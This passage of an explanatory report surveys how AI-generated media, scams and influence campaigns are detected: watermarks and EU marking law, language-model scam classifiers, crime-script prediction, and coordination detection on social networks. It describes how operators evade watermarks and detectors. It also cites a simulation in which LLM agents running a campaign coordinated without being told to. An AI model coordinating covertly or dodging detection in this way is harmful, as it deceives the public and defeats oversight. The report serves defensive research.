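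The more serious problem is a generator that never adds a mark. A text watermark like SynthID's is part of the software that picks each word, so anyone who downloads an open model and runs it with their own software can leave the watermark out. If the developer built a watermark into the model itself, it is harder to avoid.

Scammers have much more reason than honest users to avoid marks. In the earlier hypothetical set of 100,000 videos, 30,000 are machine-made, including all 1,000 scams. If a readable mark survives on 80% of the honest synthetic videos but only 20% of the scams, then 200 of the 23,400 marked videos (0.9%) are scams, compared with 800 of the 76,600 unmarked videos (1.0%). A marked video would therefore be slightly less likely to be a scam than an unmarked one.

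A mark is weak evidence of authorship too. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result carries a watermark even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could put an AI signature on human-drafted releases by using Claude to clean up or translate them. Each company also has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out another company's model. A mark can help someone overseeing AI outputs identify the system involved, but it doesn't show whether the output is honest.

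### What the law requires

Before governments required marking, companies had a commercial reason to avoid it. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to watermark text after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less. When a rule covers every provider, a company that marks its text is less likely to lose users to competitors.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market a grace period until December 2, which has now ended. Violations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Organizations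 that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Special provisions apply to artistic work and to text under human editorial control.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs are not on the Commission's list of signatories, but providers that haven't signed must still obey the law.

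Under the Code, images, audio and video that could circulate online generally need both signed metadata and a watermark. C2PA is currently the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text must be watermarked only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting, explains that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts, in a Euractiv report summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The threshold is reasonable on those grounds, but it excludes most scam text messages and social media posts.

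The Code's drafters also considered artifact detection, which they call forensic detection, but made it optional because they did not think it was mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

Providers must offer a free way to detect their marks, but the Code lets them restrict tests for text watermarks to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, partly because the results may be misleading and uncontrolled access to a detector could compromise a watermark's security. Anthropic has a public checker for files, but its text detector is still in private preview. Most people therefore cannot test a passage for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

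Open models remain a gap in the marking rules because the legal duty to mark output falls on providers of AI systems, and the Code only encourages developers to build watermarks into the underlying models. While the Code was still a draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires hidden disclosures and a free detection tool. In October 2025 the state postponed the start from January to August 2, 2026, and gave large platforms until January 2027 to begin showing users provenance data. China's labeling rules, in effect since September 1, 2025, require hidden labels in file metadata and visible or audible labels on synthetic content that could confuse the public. Platforms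 must also check for the hidden labels.

### Undisclosed AI content in political campaigns

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 American states took a narrower approach, passing laws that ban deceptive AI-generated election content or require its disclosure. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, November 2026) examines how much AI-generated content candidates publish and whether they disclose it. It covers 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator in elections from 2023 to 2025.

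The researchers collected text and images from campaign websites and X accounts, along with archived emails. Without watermarks or metadata to rely on, they used Pangram 3 to detect AI writing in text samples of at least 70 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to detect AI-generated images. The table shows the share each detector flagged. The text figures include passages that Pangram rated as a mixture of human and AI writing.

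| | Campaign websites | X posts | Emails | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 7.5% of 12,206 | 8.2% of 15,714 | 3.7% of 2,076 | 7.6% of 29,996 |
| **Images** | 10.5% of 464 | 6.1% of 104,098 | Not studied | 6.1% of 104,562 |

The text figures are more reliable because Pangram rarely flags human writing in independent tests. They are least certain for X, where samples averaged only 125 tokens. A European provider following the Code would not have to watermark a post of that length.

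The image figures are much weaker. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked GPT-5.4-mini against existing labels on 170 AI images and 170 others. It agreed with 78.3% of the labels, with 16.5% false negatives and 5.2% false positives. These percentages add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all 340 images. If so, the detector missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At that false-positive rate, it would have flagged more than the study's 6.1% of campaign images even if none were AI-generated. Its false-positive rate on campaign images must therefore have been lower than in the check, but by an unknown amount. This makes the 6.1% a poor estimate of how many campaign images were AI-generated.

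The study's combined measure of AI use in text and images rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures. This trend is somewhat more reliable than the totals, since a constant error rate would not produce a rise. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers on average.

Two of the researchers reviewed 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no AI label from either the candidate or the platform. Some of the images are probably genuine photographs that needed no label, but unless nearly all are genuine, candidates often post AI images without saying so. A search of the website text found just one disclosure, a general statement that the site contained AI-created content.

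Missing labels do not necessarily mean that candidates broke the law. Most of the state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, often only in the 30 to 120 days before an election. The researchers did not judge whether the images were deceptive, and they did not analyze video, where some of the most harmful deepfakes would appear.

Across all offices, candidates in states with an AI law did not use measurably less AI-generated content. Federal candidates in those states used slightly less, but Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that this does not show that the laws caused the difference. Candidates may also have a reason to avoid labeling even honest content. In a 2026 experiment that the study cites, voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy.

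## How do detectors read scripts, persuasion tactics and intent?

A content detector works from a written message or a speech-recognition transcript. It has to infer intent from what the writer or speaker asks for, how they respond to questions and what pressure they apply, because it can't observe intent directly.

### Three levels of analysis

Ho and colleagues propose examining a conversation at three levels: the individual request, the course of the conversation and the pressure on the recipient. They have not tested this framework, built a detector from it or shown that it would prevent more fraud than media forensics alone.

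*Act validity* concerns the request and the authority behind it. The idea comes from the speech act theory of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, which treats promises, orders and other utterances as actions with their own conditions. A promise requires an intention to keep it, and an order requires the standing to give it. An impostor who orders a bank transfer lacks that standing, but the wording alone can't reveal this, so someone has to consult company records, call back or ask a question that only the real person could answer. Under the proposed rules, an annotator marks the claim "invalid" if independent evidence contradicts it and "unverified" if nobody checks it or the speaker refuses a check.

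*Conversational coherence* concerns whether the exchange makes sense as a whole. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in a conversation normally try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give the right amount of information. Warning signs include contradictions, abrupt changes of topic, requests outside normal procedure and attempts to avoid verification. The proposed rule requires two different signs, unless one is an attempt to avoid verification, which is enough by itself. But honest people constantly break Grice's norms through sarcasm, politeness and exaggeration. They expect the listener to notice, whereas a deceiver hopes the listener won't. Ho and colleagues expect any system that can't distinguish these two cases to raise an unworkable number of false alarms.

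*Influence patterns* are the tactics that push the recipient to comply. The framework takes them from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence.

| Principle | Why it works | How a scammer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People tend to obey officials and experts | Posing as a prosecutor |
| Scarcity | Things seem more valuable when time or supply is short | Setting a one-hour deadline |
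| Social proof | People take their cue from what others do | Inflating a livestream's viewer count |
| Reciprocity | People feel obliged to return favors | Paying out a small "profit" early on |
| Commitment | People like to act consistently with earlier choices | Starting with a small deposit |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like | Sending weeks of friendly messages |
| Unity | People favor members of their own group | Claiming to share the victim's religion |

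A single tactic isn't enough under the proposed rule. An annotator needs at least two that intensify together.

Cialdini's list leaves out fear and greed, two of the strongest motives in fraud. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how scam conversations develop, combines several of his principles with "fear and intimidation", "phantom riches" and a category for made-up stories that build trust. Ho and colleagues' proposed labels include secrecy but not fear or greed. An annotator could file a threat of arrest under authority, but the fake Musk's promise to double people's cryptocurrency doesn't fit any label well.

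The three levels also overlap. If a caller refuses a callback, the claim stays unverified, the conversation becomes less cooperative and the pressure increases, so a single refusal counts at every level. An early version of the framework combined the levels into a weighted score, which could have counted the same refusal three times. In the later version, Ho and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and leave open how to combine the levels. They also warn that conversational norms differ between cultures and organizations, so a detector that works in one setting may raise more false alarms in another.

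### An urgent transfer, line by line

Suppose an accounts clerk receives a call from someone who sounds like Maria, the company's finance director, but the voice is a clone.

| The caller's words | What an annotator would mark |
|---|---|
| "It's Maria. Send $48,000 to our supplier's new account within the hour." | An identity claim and an order, both unverified; authority and urgency |
| "The whole team has signed off, and we lose the contract if it's late." | A further claim that the clerk could check; social proof and scarcity |
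| When the clerk asks for the purchase order number: "You're the one person I trust with this." | An evasive answer; liking |
| When the clerk offers to call back: "I'm boarding a plane. Stay on the line, and don't tell anyone yet." | Refusal of a check; secrecy and more urgency |

Now suppose the real Maria calls with an equally urgent request.

| The caller's words | What an annotator would mark |
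|---|---|
| "It's Maria. Send $48,000 to our supplier's new account within the hour." | An identity claim and an order, both unverified; authority and urgency |
| "The whole team has signed off, and the factory stops tomorrow if it's late." | A further claim that the clerk could check; social proof and scarcity |
| When the clerk asks for the purchase order number: "It's 4471. The invoice is in the shared folder." | A relevant answer that the clerk can check |
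| When the clerk offers to call back: "Good idea. Call the supplier too, on the number we have on file." | Acceptance of a check; no new pressure |

The annotations are identical after two lines because both callers claim authority, set a deadline and ask for money. A detector that decided at this point would have to treat the calls alike. They differ only once the clerk starts asking questions. The impostor evades a question, refuses the callback and adds pressure, while Maria answers and suggests a further check. Once the clerk has reached her on her usual number and the supplier has confirmed the account, the request is valid despite the deadline.

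This makes the clerk's questions part of the detection method. An advertisement or a voicemail gives a content detector much less evidence because nobody can question it. Even in a live call, a better-prepared impostor could quote an order number from a stolen email and offer a callback number that an accomplice answers. The transcript would then look much like a genuine one, and only a call to the number on file would expose the fraud. The real Maria, meanwhile, might actually be boarding a plane. The cues in the conversation are therefore most useful for deciding when to insist on an independent check.

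### Advertisements and single messages

In *Detecting Deepfakes and False Ads through Analysis of Text and Social Engineering Techniques*, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2025) tried to identify deepfake advertisements from their transcripts alone. They gave simple classifiers information about language features, grammatical mistakes and signs of manipulation. The classifiers distinguished fraudulent deepfake advertisements from real ones with about 90% accuracy. Ho and colleagues cite this work as early evidence that software can detect influence tactics.

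Re-encoding a video weakens its artifacts but hardly affects its transcript, as long as the speech remains intelligible, which gives a transcript classifier an advantage over an artifact detector. But a transcript classifier detects deepfakes only indirectly, since it would give the same score to an actor reading the same script. Grammatical mistakes are also a fragile clue, because a scammer can ask a language model to correct them. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of advertisement, a classifier with 90% accuracy could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 20%.

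General-purpose language models can judge messages without training on labeled scams. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 2,742 texts from Google Images, paid online workers and a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam. The researchers labeled each text as scam, clean or uncertain. They used "uncertain" when even expert annotators could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address.

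They labeled 29% of the texts uncertain. The share was 34% on Reddit, where people post because they have doubts, but it was still 24% among screenshots from workers asked for legitimate messages. A better language model would not remove this uncertainty, because the evidence needed to resolve it isn't in the text.

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, had the best overall result with a plain prompt, but it classified only 64% of the texts correctly. It caught 92% of the scams but also labeled 42% of the clean messages as scams or uncertain. Of the texts it called scams, 66% were scams, and more than half of the others were texts the annotators had found uncertain. Calling an ambiguous message a scam is a less serious error than calling a clean one a scam, though the difference may not matter to a user who constantly receives warnings.

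Smaller models were far more likely to mistake clean messages for scams. Meta's Llama 3 8B caught 98.5% of the scams but recognized only 1.9% of the clean messages. A better prompt helped some of these models considerably. When Topcuoglu and colleagues listed twelve common signs of a scam in the prompt, such as urgency and unusual forms of payment, Llama 3.1 8B went from recognizing 3% of clean messages to 42%, while the share of scams it caught fell only from 96% to 92%. The same list made o1 slightly worse.

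The researchers also broke down o1's results for 1,026 scams by type. It caught 90% of them overall.

| Type of scam | Number tested | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 121 | 99% |
| Fake invoice | 84 | 99% |
| Tech support | 39 | 97% |
| Job offer | 188 | 95% |
| Investment | 64 | 91% |
| Phishing | 133 | 88% |
| Online shop | 92 | 73% |

Package-delivery scams tend to repeat a few formulas. A fake shop is harder to recognize because its advertisement can have the same text as a real shop's, and Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that o1 also lacked information about the links. The high figures are less impressive than they look because they have no matching false-positive rates, since a legitimate message doesn't belong to any type of scam.

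A detector that learns from examples may also learn the wording of particular scams. Topcuoglu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on part of their collection. It classified 59% of the remaining test texts correctly but only 39% of 59,991 texts from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, scored 61% on the researchers' collection and 60% on the company's. This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps when scripts change. All nine models are now old, and current ones may well raise fewer false alarms.

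### Conversations that turn into scams

Many scams begin with a message that asks for nothing, such as a text to a supposedly wrong number. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams, found that language models often caught fake package or road toll notices containing a link, but had trouble with scams that try to start a conversation. The models also raised too many false alarms for real use, and additional training did not fully solve either problem.

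A detector for these scams needs to track the earlier conversation. A request for money from someone the victim met online three weeks ago is suspicious partly because of its timing, even if the wording is innocent. Reprocessing a long chat after every message takes a lot of computation, so the system in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) keeps a running summary instead.

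1. A language model checks each message from the other person for links, phone numbers and email addresses. If it finds any, other parts of the system investigate whether they belong to the company or brand that the sender claims to represent.
2. After the first three messages, another component summarizes the conversation. It records who the sender claims to be and who the sender seems to be, and assigns a threat level.
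3. It updates the summary every five messages if it sees no threat and every two if the threat is high.
4. A final component uses the summary, the latest messages and the results of the checks to decide whether the conversation is heading toward a scam.

The system classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations correctly. The collection covers eight types of scam and includes some conversations simulated by a language model. The system also caught all 83 romance frauds in a separate collection, but that figure covers only scams, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

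The more informative test used 76 harmless conversations that open like scams. The system wrongly flagged five, or 6.6%. With so few conversations, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. It is presumably lower for ordinary chats, which resemble scams less. The system did much better than the general models did on single messages, but the two tests used different material, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from memory.

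### Crime scripts

A running summary records what has happened. Some detectors also use knowledge of what usually happens next. Criminologists call the ordered steps of a crime its crime script, an idea Derek Cornish set out in 1994. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to follow the five-stage script of a common phone scam in South Korea, in which the caller poses as a prosecutor's investigator.

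1. *Introduction.* The caller confirms the victim's name and claims to work for the Seoul Central District Prosecutors' Office.
2. *The case.* The caller asks whether the victim knows a certain man, who doesn't exist, and explains that investigators have arrested his fraud ring and found bank accounts in the victim's name.
3. *The victim's involvement.* The victim must now prove that someone stole their identity. The caller mentions compensation for victims and punishment for anyone who sold an account.
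4. *Preparation for an interview.* The caller forbids the victim to discuss the case and asks for a quiet place, because other voices would supposedly make the recording useless as evidence.
5. *The interview.* The caller asks which banks the victim uses and how much is in each account. If a stated balance is wrong, the caller warns, the account may be frozen and a warrant may follow.

The request for financial details comes only in the final stage, so a detector that relies on it will react late. In the fourth stage, the caller isolates the victim from anyone who might recognize the scam, presenting this as legal procedure. An investigator's request for a quiet room is unremarkable on its own, but suspicious when it comes between a story about a stranger's arrest and questions about bank balances.

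Kim and colleagues used 571 calls that the Korean National Police Agency had on record from 2015 to 2019. Two professional crime profilers labeled what the scammer was trying to do at each point, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging for content detection, but the profilers had an easier task than the one Ho and colleagues have in mind, because they were identifying the steps of a single known script. Annotating influence patterns requires recognizing pressure in any kind of conversation.

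To check that the scammers really followed a script, the researchers counted how often one step came directly after another. They then compared each count with the number they would expect from a statistical model:

standardized residual = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the prediction error

A value of 2 or more indicates that a sequence occurred more often than chance would readily explain, and 251 sequences met this threshold. This regularity makes prediction possible. The highest value was 74, for a sequence that occurred 135 times, in which the caller asked the victim to state their name for the record and then asked again about the fictional suspect.

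The researchers then cut the calls into partial conversations and added an equal number of harmless examples, in which a police officer asks someone to come to the station, for a total of 22,712 items. For each item, a model had to decide whether it was a scam and, if so, predict the scammer's next line and explain the purpose of the current one. Kim and colleagues trained several small open models on this task and compared them with commercial models that received instructions but no training on it.

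They report false alarms and misses as shares of all test items. About half of the items must be genuine calls, because an untrained model that flagged everything was right 50% of the time. The table therefore doubles their figures to approximate the rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Genuine calls flagged | Scams missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, before training | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, after training | 98% | 2% | 2% |
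| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 66% | 0% |

The commercial models missed almost no scams, but they misclassified many police officers as scammers. The trained model did better almost entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. Training worked less well for SOLAR, a model about the same size as EEVE, which afterward raised almost no false alarms but missed about 30% of the scams.

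The harmless calls may have been too easy to recognize. In both of the paper's examples, a traffic officer named Sergeant Lee Cheol-soo calls about drunk driving and arranges an appointment, though the two calls come from different police stations. This suggests the researchers wrote the harmless calls from a template. If so, a model could reach high accuracy by learning the template, without learning much about what separates honest officials from impostors. The officer also doesn't ask for financial information in either example. A call from a bank's real fraud department, which might well ask about recent payments, would be a harder and more useful test. The scam calls cover only one script in one country and are at least seven years old.

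EEVE scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 for predicting the scammer's next line, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4o. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed well with those of two human experts. Explaining the scammer's purpose required less special training, and EEVE scored 0.80 on that task, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o.

### Do predictions help the person on the phone?

Kim and colleagues wanted to show potential victims these predictions during a call. A person who reads what the caller will say next and then hears it has a strong reason to hang up. To test the idea, they played a simulated prosecutor scam to 90 adults, who knew the call might be genuine or fraudulent and rated their suspicion from 1 to 7 at each stage. One group received no warning, another received one warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw predictions throughout.

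| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for financial information | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Threat of a summons | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The differences among the three groups were statistically significant at these two stages but not earlier. Most of the difference was between people who received some warning and people who received none, and predictions added only 0.1 to 0.3 points to the effect of a single warning. Kim and colleagues, however, conclude that predictions work and that a single warning does not. They dismiss the single warning because it did not significantly raise average suspicion over the whole call, but that average includes three stages before the warning appeared.

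The prediction group also saw a message identifying the call as a scam, with the police agency's logo, and heard an alert tone. The researchers had selected accurate predictions in advance, whereas a live system would sometimes be wrong. Since everyone listened to a scam, the experiment can't show whether predictions would make people distrust a genuine prosecutor.

Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, developed a similar aid for text messages. A language model privately shows the user what a scammer would write next. Its predictions should closely match the messages that follow if the conversation is a scam, and look out of place if it is honest. Tan and colleagues trained the model on 812 conversations, most of which OpenAI's models had written as variations on real scams. They found that the aid helped people recognize scams, particularly fake job offers, but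 that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to help from an AI.

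## What can the behavior of accounts and campaigns reveal?

A post in a propaganda campaign often contains no request or obvious pressure, so a content detector may miss it. How the accounts behave can still reveal the campaign. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this kind of detection assumes genuine users act with some individuality. A group of accounts that keeps sharing the same things is therefore suspicious, even if each account looks normal on its own. Comparing accounts also gives a detector many posts to analyze, which provide more evidence than one short message.

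### Measuring how alike two accounts are

Many coordination detectors use some version of a method from *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020).

1. The detector lists what each account shared, such as links, hashtags and other people's posts. To include timing, it can count a match only when two accounts share the same thing within, say, an hour.
2. It gives rare items more weight, since two accounts that both share the day's biggest news story may have little else in common.
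3. It calculates a similarity for every pair of accounts.
4. It drops the weak links. The 2020 study kept only the strongest 0.5%.
5. An investigator examines the clusters of accounts that remain connected.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use these formulas for the weight of an item and the similarity of two accounts:

*w*ⱼ = ln(1 + *N* / *n*ⱼ)

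similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *x*_aj *x*_bj / (√(Σⱼ *x*_aj²) × √(Σⱼ *x*_bj²))

Here *N* is the number of accounts in the data, *n*ⱼ is the number that shared item *j*, and *x*_aj is the number of times account *a* shared item *j*, multiplied by the item's weight. The similarity is 0 if two accounts have no items in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose the data cover 1,000 accounts. Half shared a popular news story, four shared an obscure blog, and four shared a bakery's website. The news story gets a weight of 1.10, and the blog and the bakery's website each get 5.53. Three of the accounts shared these items as follows.

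| Account | News story | Blog | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ana's weighted counts are 2.20, 11.05 and 0, and Ben's are 1.10, 16.58 and 0. Their similarity is (2.20 × 1.10 + 11.05 × 16.58) / (11.27 × 16.61) ≈ 0.99. Ana and Cleo share only the popular story, so their similarity is 0.04, compared with 0.50 without the weights. A detector would keep the link between Ana and Ben and drop the others.

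*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applies the method to a real dispute. It compares users by the accounts they reposted and by their hashtags, links, words and images, and combines these five measures of similarity. The 11 largest clusters contained 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 that had any similarity to another account. The study treats these clusters as possible campaigns or factions, because the calculation can't distinguish a paid network from a group of committed supporters.

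### Similarity that arises by chance

Busy accounts share more of the same items than quiet ones do, even when nobody coordinates them. Silva and colleagues correct for this by simulating random sharing 100,000 times, keeping each account as active and each item as popular as in the real data. They count how often chance produces a similarity at least as high as the real one. In data on a Cuban influence operation (a covert campaign to shape public opinion), two pairs of accounts had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance produced a value that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair. A detector with a fixed similarity threshold would treat the two pairs alike, and would flag many people who simply post a lot.

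The researchers tested the method on nine collections of accounts that platforms had attributed to influence operations, along with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, but results varied widely between operations. It separated campaign accounts from ordinary ones almost perfectly for a Venezuelan operation and reached 0.97 for the Cuban one. For one of the Iranian operations it scored 0.34, meaning it usually rated ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's own.

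These figures also leave out many accounts. The method can score an account only if it has at least ten suitable posts and has shared enough items that other accounts also shared, and only about half of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts qualified. A network that spreads its posts thinly over many accounts would mostly go unscored. The method doesn't use timing, though, so a detector that did might do better.

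### Faces that keep coming back

Reuse can link videos as well as accounts. Corrons and colleagues at Gen started with videos that their system had already labeled as scams. Software extracted the faces, converted each one to a compact numerical description and grouped similar faces. The most frequent faces included celebrities such as Elon Musk, but also synthetic presenters who didn't imitate any particular person. A scammer can give such a presenter a new script or language for each video, with no real person to complain about being impersonated.

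The spoken message and other content determined whether a video was labeled a scam, and the face only connected related videos. Grouping faces also takes fewer resources than analyzing every video for signs of generation. However, the method is a proof of concept from Gen, a security vendor, which published no counts or error rates. The researchers searched only scam videos, so they can't say how often the same faces appear in honest ones. Scammers could also generate a new face for every video, which would leave nothing to group.

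### How AI developers traced campaigns

AI developers have evidence that outsiders lack, because they can see what an operator typed. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic said in September 2026 that social media companies can detect an operation once its posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see it earlier, when the operator is using Claude to build it. In an earlier case, Anthropic used classifiers and analyzed large numbers of conversations to find a business that ran more than a hundred bot accounts for paying clients.

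Published cases usually combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles about African politics and whom OpenAI found through a tip from Meta. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database, and his photograph matched an old profile of a law student in St. Petersburg. A Facebook page in the same network, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5". The operator had asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, apparently to make the text look less like AI. That might make the text harder to recognize as generated, but it would not remove the evidence against Godsin's biography.

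OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another investigation, which began with AI-written posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with an address in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from other publications, some under the wrong author's name. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI's models had not generated the articles, so searching the website for traces of ChatGPT would have missed most of the deception.

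In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), account behavior was the main evidence linking two groups. The first was a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, whom OpenAI had banned and who wrote posts attacking American technology policy. The second was a group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, but none of those posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. Accounts in one group reposted the other's content, and accounts from both quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This is reasonable evidence of a connection, though OpenAI had a stake in the case because the posts attacked its product.

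The most successful operation of this kind that OpenAI has reported used little AI-written propaganda. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a fake research center in Latin America, the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact. Its Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Much of the center's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know who they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

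These reports show what investigators can find but are a poor guide to how often they find it, because developers choose which cases to publish and the reports give no rate of missed operations or wrongful bans. Operators can also move to models that no developer monitors. When ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI still found traces of the campaign on other sites, because the same user later asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that mentioned one of the campaign's hashtags.

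### Tests on AI-written campaigns

Detectors that identify coordinated accounts by repeated text or links are poorly suited to campaigns written by language models, which can reword a message for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured this effect by adding invented channels to a dataset of 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. They posted nothing on Telegram itself. For each invented channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that promoted a fictional story.

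The table shows each detector's AUC for separating the invented channels from the real ones.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Shared link: 1.00 | No link: about chance |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
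| Similar words | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without such names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Timing was as easy to disguise as wording. An operator only has to spread the posts over a few hours, which requires no AI. Similarity of meaning was much harder to disguise. The detector converts each post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, using the same scale for English and Russian, and looks for close matches within six hours. It therefore caught bilingual campaigns as easily as those in one language.

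The scores in the bottom right of the table overstate how well the detector works. When ten invented channels each posted one vague claim a day in their own style, the AUC was 0.87, but only about 3% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch eight of the ten, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32 false alarms if all 195 were active. A slow campaign could therefore go unnoticed among real channels that resemble one another.

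Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns inside a simulation in which a language model wrote most of the ordinary channels too. Detection by meaning fell to an AUC of about 0.6, mainly because the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones, and partly because the campaign channels posted more cover material. The simulation exaggerates what would happen on a real platform, since one model wrote these ordinary channels in response to the same news. Still, campaigns may become harder to find as more honest users write with AI.

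AI agents may also coordinate without being told to. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, all run by language models. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When the researchers told them only which other agents were on their side, the agents' texts became more alike and they reposted more of the same content. The effect was nearly as strong as when the agents regularly voted on a strategy.

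A detector could look for these patterns. Orlando and colleagues measured reposting with the same similarity formula that Silva and colleagues used, but they did not test a detector, and their agents were not told to hide. Real operators do try to hide. OpenAI describes a work report, which a user asked ChatGPT to edit, that recommended using backup accounts and handling each account separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

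### Genuine groups that look coordinated

Coordination is not evidence of AI or deception. Activists share petitions, agree on hashtags and post at the same hour to attract attention. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes, viral trends and shared identity can align people's behavior without any plan.

In the Telegram test, the rate of false alarms varied widely between groups of channels. At the threshold that caught 80% of the quiet campaign's channels, the meaning detector flagged 30% of genuine channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the word-based detector instead flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Some of these groups are too small for precise rates.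 Channels that relayed the same sources as their neighbors were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested broadcast channels. Organized activists might trigger even more false alarms because they often post the same material on purpose. People whom a campaign has persuaded can also be flagged by mistake. In the simulation, 10 to 15 ordinary channels repeated a campaign's story after some of them had followed the campaign's channels, and the detector flagged many of these ordinary channels as members of the campaign. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on very active genuine users, since testing on randomly chosen users makes detection look easier than it is.

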